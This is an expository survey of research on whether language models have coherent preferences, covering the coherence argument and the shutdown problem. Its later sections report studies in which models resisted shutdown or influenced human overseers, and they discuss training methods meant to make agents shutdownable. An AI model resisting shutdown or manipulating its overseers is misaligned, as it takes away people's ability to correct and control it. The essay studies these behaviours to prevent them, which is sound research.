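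Many models favour whichever option comes first, so researchers ask each question in both orders. Suppose a model chooses portfolio X 95% of the time when X comes first, but only 27% of the time when Y comes first. The logarithm of the odds on X is about 3 when X comes first and −1 when Y does. Buchanan and Foster average the two, which gives about 1, and treat the model as preferring X. Averaging cancels any constant bonus for coming first. But if asked only once, this model will usually choose whichever portfolio is listed first.

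A tendency to pick the first option can also make a model look more or less rational than it is. If the experimenter always lists x before y, y before z and x before z, a model with this tendency will seem to have transitive preferences. If the experimenter shuffles the order within each pair, the same tendency can produce a cycle.

Researchers also need a rule for when variable answers count as a preference. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) apply three standards. The most lenient requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair. A stricter version raises this to 90%. The third lets the model switch between several rankings if each one is transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues made the same allowance when they reanalysed the choices of Tversky's students.

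### Why forced choices look complete

Buchanan and Foster's completeness index is the probability that a model names one of the options on offer. Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.9, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. The index measures how well a model keeps to the required format, since a model told to answer "A" or "B" will nearly always do so, whether or not it has a ranking. The ice-cream vendor who cannot rank her pitches would get a perfect score if she always named one.

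*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests completeness by asking a model to choose between two options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, presented in both orders. The model may answer "Indifferent". The paper counts a violation if the model cannot decide or if its choice changes with the order. A violation does not always mean that the model's ranking is incomplete, because the order may affect its choice when it is close to indifferent.

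### Transitivity in choices about money

Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity by checking whether a model that ranked one portfolio above a second, and the second above a third, also chose the first over the third. Making that last choice at random would score 0.5 on average. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical portfolios alike | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
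|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

The scores for identical portfolios, unlike the transitivity scores, are not corrected for position. A score near zero means the model almost always gave the same letter when A and B were the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But it shows how strongly the model favors one letter, and that preference could decide which portfolio the investor gets when two are nearly equal.

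These choices are also unusually easy to make consistently, because each portfolio has only two numbers and any model that combines them by a fixed formula will rank the portfolios transitively.

### Transitivity in choices about right and wrong

Wasson and colleagues gave five models the harder task of judging which of two wrongs was worse, such as hurting someone physically or betraying a friend or ally. Seven kinds of wrong made 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of examples, ranging from most to least severe, and presented each set in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all.

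| Standard | Sets of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

Random answers to 21 such questions would fit a single ranking only about once in 416 times, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the lenient standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in six. DeepSeek V3.2 met the lenient standard in nine sets but the 90% standard in none, so its rankings were usually consistent but weak.

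Reversing the order within each pair changed the model's ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and example set. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Averaging hides this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single transitive ranking, and their rankings were nearly identical. Gemini's averaged answers also fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. For example, suppose a model always chooses x over y, y over z and z over x in one order, and makes the opposite choices in the other order. Both sets of answers are cycles, but they average to 50% for every pair, which a mixture of transitive rankings can produce.

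### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested a consequence of transitivity. If a model prefers A to B, and an improved version of A to A, it should prefer the improved version to B. They used 100 statements describing possible outcomes, each in seven versions from least to most desirable. A model compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the versions improve, the model should never become less likely to choose them.

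Across 16 model configurations, the answers met this condition in 59.5% of cases on average. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The table shows models tested both with and without reasoning, where reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
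| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But after a statement was improved, some models became less likely to choose it over an unrelated one. The scores were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, and highest for those about life and species.

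The test is stricter than Myerson's axiom in one respect, because a model fails if it chooses a statement 95% of the time and its improved version 90% of the time, even though it clearly prefers both to the alternative. But a model can also pass easily, by rejecting all seven versions every time. Opus 4.6 changed its choices relatively little as the statements improved, which may partly explain its high score. Opus 4.6 also wrote the seven versions, with human checks and another model as judge, which could have raised its score.

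Reasoning raised the score in five of the six rows, most for the smallest GPT-5.4 model. Tak and colleagues also found that, in several model families, models with reasoning satisfied their four axioms more often. GLM-4.5 is an exception, so reasoning doesn't guarantee more consistent answers.

It is less clear whether bigger or more capable models do better. GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller Mini version, with or without reasoning. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models from 10 companies and found that cycles became rarer as capability rose. For choices between questions to answer, the correlation was −0.67, or −0.60 when they left out models that strongly favoured one position. For choices between work tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

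Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the models with position bias, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That makes sense for judging whether someone could exploit a model. The results without those models are more informative about whether more capable models rank the tasks themselves more consistently.

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores do not describe the best models of late 2026.

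### Independence of irrelevant alternatives is not substitution

Buchanan and Foster found that language models complied least with the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They first offered each model portfolios A and B, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than both. The third portfolio should not change the odds of choosing A over B. A model whose odds shift from 80–20 to 60–40 still favours A but scores only 0.55 out of 1. The 12 models scored between 0.122 and 0.920.

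Despite its name, independence of irrelevant alternatives is unrelated to the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. Myerson's axioms constrain preferences between pairs of lotteries. They don't cover how the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the menu, so a model could do badly on this test and still satisfy all of them.

High scores can mislead in the same way. All 12 models scored 1.000 on what Buchanan and Foster call monotonicity, a preference for portfolios with a higher return and a lower standard deviation. The investor from the section on monotonicity, who dislikes variance enough to refuse a free chance at $100, would also score 1.000, even though refusing violates Myerson's axiom.

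### Testing substitution itself

Tak and colleagues test the independence axiom directly. In their example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. The axiom requires this choice to match the model's choice between $30 and $20 for certain. But anyone who prefers more money to less will take the $30 option both times, including someone with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences who makes Allais's choices. Questions like this therefore cannot detect the violations Allais had in mind.

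The prompt also includes an instruction to maximize the model's monetary gain. A model that complies shows that it can follow an instruction and compare payoffs, which is weak evidence about any preferences of its own.

Their continuity test has the same instruction. It compares $20 with a gamble between $30 and $10, raises the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checks whether the model switches to the gamble only once. Switching back and forth would violate monotonicity rather than continuity. No finite list of choices can show that a model violates continuity.

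A better test of substitution would use Allais's common-ratio problem. The first question would offer a choice between a sure prize and a larger prize that is likely but not certain. The second would offer the same prizes at a quarter of those chances. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that random variation in answers can bias this test against expected utility.

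Suppose a model's log odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to the difference in expected utility, and it chooses a sure prize over a gamble 80% of the time. A second question divides the chances of winning in both options by four. This also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the model chooses the safer option only 59% of the time. If its answers vary independently, it will choose the sure prize and then the riskier gamble in 33% of cases, and make the opposite choices in only 12%. An experimenter might mistake this for the Allais pattern, although the underlying utilities satisfy independence. Comparing the majority choices avoids the mistake, because the model favours the safer option in both questions.

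Tak and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Ellsberg's problem by offering it a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a similar bet with unknown odds. It strongly favoured the known odds, even with reasoning. As with the baseball bets, this violates Myerson's axioms only if the model also prefers the known bet when the winning and losing colours in the unknown bet are swapped.

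*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests models on Ellsberg's question and other published problems, such as one about birth records at two hospitals. The models' training text probably includes these problems and discussions of how people usually answer them. A model may therefore avoid the unknown odds because it is reproducing those usual answers, or satisfy the axioms because it is reproducing the textbook correction.

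Researchers can reduce this risk by inventing new problems. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses two made-up currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which are worth the same. It tells models that people prefer one currency, and reverses this preference in another version. If a model's choices follow the change, the model is copying what it has been told about people.

### Whether the answers express preferences

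Tak and colleagues print the reasoning that Qwen3-4B produced when asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model wrote that an AI cannot receive money, considered the answer "Indifferent", raised the possibility that the user was testing it, and finally chose $30. Most of this reasoning is about which answer the user expects, so the choice is much weaker evidence of wanting the money than the same choice by a person would be.

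Wang and colleagues try to give the choices consequences by making a model carry out the task it picks. They use "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models feel anything. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two kinds of task required answers of the same length. This is hard to explain as a guess about the right answer, since neither version is more correct.

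Models' choices between described outcomes predict their behaviour less well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

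| Difference between the two prompts | Version expected to be better | How often judges preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an instruction to try hard | With the instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" writer | 61.2% |

Other language models judged the texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. A reward that the model had ranked highly made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were able to do better, since the instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28.

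An agent that cares about the outcome should want a higher chance of the better prize, and writing a better essay would raise that chance. The models may have given the sponsor's promise little weight because it was clearly part of an exercise. But they wrote worse essays when the sponsor planned to fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, so they did not ignore such promises entirely.

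Other comparisons also find a gap between answers and actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to a model's answers and uses them to predict what the model will do in the last round of a game, when it no longer needs to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

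In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they estimated how bad each model considered each kind of mistake. For example, if missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, a consistent decision-maker should diagnose the disease whenever its probability exceeds 20%. The models were partly consistent by this standard, but all of them struggled to describe the priorities their decisions implied.

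Part of the inconsistency may come from asking questions in separate conversations, where a model has no access to its earlier answers. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a program answering by text prediction is bound to contradict itself across such conversations. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of two mutually exclusive claims, A and B, and therefore 0.8 to "A or B". If it always produces the likelier answer, it will answer that A is false, B is false, and "A or B" is true.

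Preferences can go wrong in a similar way. The academic adviser from the section on transitivity had three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB. A model that assigned each an equal probability of being correct, and always gave the more probable answer when comparing two options, would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Goldstein's argument assumes that an ideally rational model would remain uncertain about such questions. A model that was sure of one ranking would avoid the cycle, which fits the perfect transitivity scores some models get for portfolios. Goldstein also suggests that we might treat a single conversation, rather than the model, as the agent. Within a conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account because they are part of the text it continues. On that view, a cycle spread over three conversations is no more evidence of irrationality than a disagreement between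 three people.

### Axioms as checks and training signals

Inconsistent answers can lead to losses, whatever the answers express. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that people can exploit models with money pumps and with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. He proposes using representation theorems to find such inconsistencies and remove them through training.

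Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the model loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Given a long list of a model's probabilities, a computer can search for the set of bets that guarantees the largest loss. That loss is zero exactly when a single probability distribution fits the whole list.

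Most ways of grading forecasts require the true result, such as whether it rained, but this one uses only the model's own answers, so developers can generate as many questions as they like. They could also add the loss as a penalty during training, which would push the model towards consistent answers.

Andrews describes similar checks for choices. In one, a model divides a budget among goods at various prices, and its choices are scored by how close they come to maximizing some utility function. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 in a 2023 study of this kind by Chen and colleagues, though with only two goods at a time. Another check tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could together explain how a model bets on uncertain events. Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

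Extra reasoning helps here too, but it doesn't remove all inconsistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that found substantial inconsistencies in the forecasts of models that used extended reasoning. The study also found that more consistent models forecast more accurately. In other work he cites, further training made models' probabilities more consistent.

A model could pass these checks and still give bad answers. For example, a model that was always certain of dry weather would lose nothing to a Dutch book, even if it often rained. The choice of axioms also matters. Penalizing every departure from expected utility would remove ambiguity aversion, which Andrews notes some people may want in a system that faces real uncertainty. A penalty based on state-independent utility would also discourage a model from valuing an umbrella more in the rain.

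Developers who train a model to satisfy the axioms still have to decide what it should value. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one to be nearly risk-neutral and the other to be more cautious, and each version's choices closely matched its target. Each target is a utility function, so both versions could satisfy the axioms and still recommend different investments to the same customer.

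## Whether capable artificial agents will satisfy the axioms

Developers could train AI systems to satisfy the axioms, but some writers expect capable systems to end up satisfying them even if nobody aims for it. Their reasoning, often called the coherence argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, a series of choices can leave it worse off by its own standards.
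2. Capable agents will avoid such losses.
3. Capable agents will therefore behave as if they were maximizing expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with first suggesting an argument like this in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with developing it in 2015. Early versions relied on the idea that an AI system, being software, could rewrite itself to remove any preferences that others might exploit.

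People who accept the argument often predict dangerous behaviour. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so they think an expected-utility maximizer would do both, and would resist attempts to change its goals. If the argument works, we can know something about machines that nobody has built yet without knowing how they will work or what goals they will have.

### What the theorems prove

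In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports the claim that violating the axioms leads to such losses. Representation theorems, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Myerson, connect axioms with the expected utility formula and do not involve losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

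The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each thing the agent might observe. Roughly, if no other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some, the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the theorem uses a number to measure how well the agent does in each circumstance, so it already assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

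A money pump leads to a loss only under further premises about how the agent chooses. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump for completeness by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent.

Yudkowsky replied online that he could fill the gap himself. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. If the agent could not rank two goods, it would have no reason to object to swapping them, so he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle. After establishing completeness and transitivity this way, he would rely on the Complete Class Theorem for the rest of the argument.

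Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cyclic preferences, and that the rule about rejected options blocks the swaps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot rank A against C. Its preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Another participant in the debate suggested offering the agent A or C, then charging it a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. If the agent takes C and makes both exchanges, it ends up with A and two pence less. But an agent that foresees these offers will take A at the start.

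Thornley conceded one case. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, it will pay a penny to exchange C for B, pay another to exchange B for A, and then trade A for C plus a penny. This leaves it with C again and one penny less than it started with.

This exchange leaves the coherence argument without a theorem to support it, but it doesn't show that capable agents will violate the axioms. Thornley accepts that agents trained in the usual way may still maximize expected utility for some other reason.

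### Filling the gaps in long plans

A further objection is that an agent following Thornley's rule gradually completes its preferences as it makes choices. The problem is worse when chance decides which choices it will face. Suppose the ice-cream vendor lets a program choose the pitch. The program scores pitches for takings and pleasantness but has no settled way to weigh takings against pleasantness. The council tosses a coin to decide which two pitches to offer.

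| Coin | One pitch on offer | The other pitch on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 8 for takings, 0 for pleasantness | 0 for takings, 4 for pleasantness |
| Tails | 4 for takings, 0 for pleasantness | 0 for takings, 8 for pleasantness |

In each row, the program cannot rank the two pitches, so it may take either one. If it takes the pleasant pitch on heads and the profitable one on tails, its expected score is 2 on both scales. The opposite choices would give it 4 on both. The rule about rejected options does not prevent the worse pair of choices, because the program never turns down a pitch that is better than the one it takes.

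To avoid such plans, the program has to coordinate its choices on heads and tails. Giving takings and pleasantness equal weight in both cases would be enough. As the number of possible offers grows, the unbeaten plans come close to those of a program that uses one fixed weight throughout, as an agent with complete preferences does.

Thornley replies that an agent that foresees the possible offers can choose a good plan without changing its preferences. If it doesn't foresee them, its loss comes from ignorance, which can also hurt an agent with complete preferences. This is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but it concedes much of the critic's point. The program could still use a different weight for its next plan, but if it makes one plan for its whole life, its behaviour will be hard to distinguish from expected-utility maximization.

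### A pressure, not a guarantee

Bales also rejects the coherence argument, though he suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict what AI systems will do. His first objection is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that puts survival strictly before money would pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of death. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

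Bales also doubts that capable agents will remove every preference that someone could exploit. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cycles even if each director's preferences are transitive, yet companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone discovers it and can take advantage of it. A swindler can also exploit an agent with consistent preferences by lying to it.

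Removing violations takes effort that developers could spend making the system better at something else, such as understanding the stock market. Calculating expected utility exactly is also intractable when an agent distinguishes very many states of the world. And an agent with cyclic preferences might not want a more consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences might pay to exchange C for A, even though the original agent prefers C.

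Bales concludes that training and competition will probably push AI systems towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet and where others are likely to exploit them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also describes a pressure towards coherence. An agent may correct its own preferences, its makers may correct them, or more consistent competitors may outperform it. She leaves open how strong this pressure is and notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

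The mixed results from tests of larger and more capable language models also fit a pressure better than a guarantee.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if capable agents do maximize expected utility, knowing this may help us very little in predicting what they will do. Describing the options in more detail can make an apparent cycle disappear, as it did for the person choosing between Rome and mountaineering. Similarly, an agent in one of Bales's examples pays a penny each time to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, but it may value each item differently at each trade.

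In the same way, any behaviour maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Grace discusses a version of this objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which a creature lies twitching on the ground. Some utility function makes each twitch optimal, but the creature is no threat to anyone, so maximizing expected utility is not enough to make an agent dangerous.

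Grace replies that an observer may be able to invent a utility function that the agent does not have. In her example, an automated assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered.

An observer could say that the assistant likes this exact sequence of purchases. But if the mechanism that produces its choices favours both gym access and saving money, and weighs them differently each time, the assistant or its developer has a reason to make the weights consistent. Doing so would probably make the assistant better at buying gym memberships rather than give it a preference for that sequence. Coherence can therefore make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

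This reply requires the system to have something like internal preferences, and the prediction depends on what those preferences are about. Bales similarly concludes that the argument is informative only when we can say which utility functions an AI system is likely to have. We might learn this from current training methods, but much of the prediction would then come from that knowledge rather than from the axioms.

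### Leaving gaps on purpose

If capable agents can have incomplete preferences, developers might be able to use that incompleteness to make the agents safer. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley looks for preferences that would make an agent shut down when people want it to and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and we want it not to care whether it runs for a short or a long time. If its preferences are complete, it must be exactly indifferent between the two runs. Adding one paperclip to the long run would then give it a reason to resist shutdown, and adding one to the short run would give it a reason to seek shutdown. If the two runs are instead incomparable for the agent, a small improvement to either one does not make the agent prefer it.

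In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The paperclip maker would prefer the run with more paperclips if both runs were the same length. It would have no preference between runs of different lengths, however many paperclips each produced. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two runs chooses between them at random.

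An agent that resisted shutdown at random would not be much use. But Thornley argues that a competent agent never chooses directly between lengths of time before shutdown, because it gives every length some probability whatever it does, and resisting shutdown only changes those probabilities. He also expects competent agents not to give anything up to change the odds of outcomes they have no preference between. For example, someone with no favourite flavour would not bribe an ice-cream seller to bias a prize wheel towards one flavour.

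His paperclip example shows how this works.

| Choice | If the run ends early | If the run ends late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting makes a late shutdown much more likely. Thornley's agent compares resisting and not resisting separately for each length of time it might run. Not resisting gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it allows shutdown.

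If the comparisons for different lengths disagree, the agent adds up its expected utilities for each length without weighting them by how probable each length is. Thornley notes that this makes the agent's preferences complete in practice, because all the options it actually has involve the same possible lengths.

Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps in advance to protect itself. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but Thornley is trying to design a safe agent, so he cares only whether developers can train one to do it.

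However, ignoring the probabilities of the lengths violates objective substitution and can lead the agent to plan to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent must decide, before a coin is tossed, whether to allow or resist shutdown if the coin lands heads. Heads leads to the lottery in the table above. Tails gives an even chance of ending early with 10 paperclips or late with none.

| Plan | Average paperclips if the run ends early | Average paperclips if the run ends late |
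|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown on heads | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Resist shutdown on heads | 8.3 | 1.3 |

Resisting now looks better for both lengths. It makes an early end on heads rare, so most early ends happen on tails, where they come with 10 paperclips. So the agent would plan to resist, although it would rather allow shutdown once the coin had landed heads. Thornley's proof does not cover this case, because it relies on the assumption that resisting leaves the agent worse off when each length is considered separately. But if developers had trained the agent to stick to its plans, it might carry out this plan.

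### Training an agent not to mind

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tested a training method on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the same method on neural networks in many grids, and on a small language model that read descriptions of similar games.

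The method lowers the reward for choosing the same length too often. Suppose an agent has played ten rounds and chosen the long game eight times. With the setting used for the grids, the method multiplies the reward for another long game by 0.9³ (about 0.73) and the reward for a short game by 0.9⁻³ (about 1.37). The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

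In the results below, usefulness is the number of coins the agent collected as a share of those available in the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose two lengths equally often. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms. All the tests used new grids or prompts.

| System | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new training |
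|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Language model, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could earn more by influencing a human overseer. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% after the new training. The drop is large, but under the theory, the agent should never give up anything to influence its shutdown.

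A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested models that could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The paper's training method reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts where interfering was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. The trained models would therefore almost never interfere if they always gave their most likely answer, but would still interfere in about a quarter of cases if they picked answers according to their probabilities.

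These games are far simpler than the work that companies now give to AI agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a more realistic test by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. The agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usefulness score hides a serious loss of performance. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game gives it time to collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses the short game half the time. It would do so even if the long game offered a thousand coins, and its usefulness score would still be perfect.

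He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar example, about paying someone to protect a parked car, and replies that his agent is not making this mistake, because the taxpayer prefers freedom to jail while the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's user may still want the thousand coins.

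Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They expect this to be less of a problem in settings where, unlike in these games, an agent cannot simply choose how long it will run. In those settings, the agent should act like someone who is certain she cannot affect when she will die but still has reasons to work well. They have not tested this yet.

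Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown problem is hard enough to justify these costs. Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down can change the agent's preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent cares about interfering with the shutdown button only for its effects, but an agent that respects people's wishes may well care about the interference itself once they have asked it to stop.

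Some experiments support Thorstad's doubts. He describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked on maths problems and learned that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In another study he cites, clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models.

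If clear requests are enough, developers do not need to build agents with gaps in their preferences. But Thornley intends his proposal as a backstop for cases where training has failed to make an agent care about such requests. The experiments provide little evidence about those cases, so the main disagreement is over how likely they are.

### Putting shutdown first

Developers could instead give obeying a shutdown instruction strict priority over all other goals, which violates continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) first considers giving the agent a fixed bonus for obeying. The bonus must depend on what the human wants, or the agent will try to cause shutdown when nobody has asked for it.

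Suppose the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 4. The agent will obey if disobeying would let it complete two more tasks, but not if it would let it complete three. A larger bonus only increases the number of extra tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but infinity plus 4 is no greater than infinity plus 1, so the agent would no longer prefer good work to bad.

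A lexicographic utility avoids both problems. Its first number records whether the agent obeys the shutdown instruction, and its second records the value of the agent's work, so no amount of work can outweigh disobedience.

An agent would have difficulty learning this priority from examples of human choices. If the examples do not record whether the human wanted a shutdown, the agent may learn to prefer whichever choice was more common. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the priority in and using examples only to teach the agent about its other tasks. Building the priority in is easier for an agent with an explicit utility function than for a language model, which has no such function for developers to edit.

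They also warn that the people who provide the examples may have gaps in their preferences. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they cannot rank the two. Someone forced to choose may give different answers on different days and so appear irrational. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot that sees her as irrational and is certain of what she wants will act without consulting her.

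Strict priorities are also hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest priority is not to kill. It might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for what follows, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

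But even a clear instruction may not reach the agent. If every task carries a tiny chance that the agent will miss a shutdown command, an agent that puts obedience strictly first will do no work, just as someone who puts survival strictly first almost never gets to consider anything else. An agent that ignored tiny chances would also violate monotonicity.
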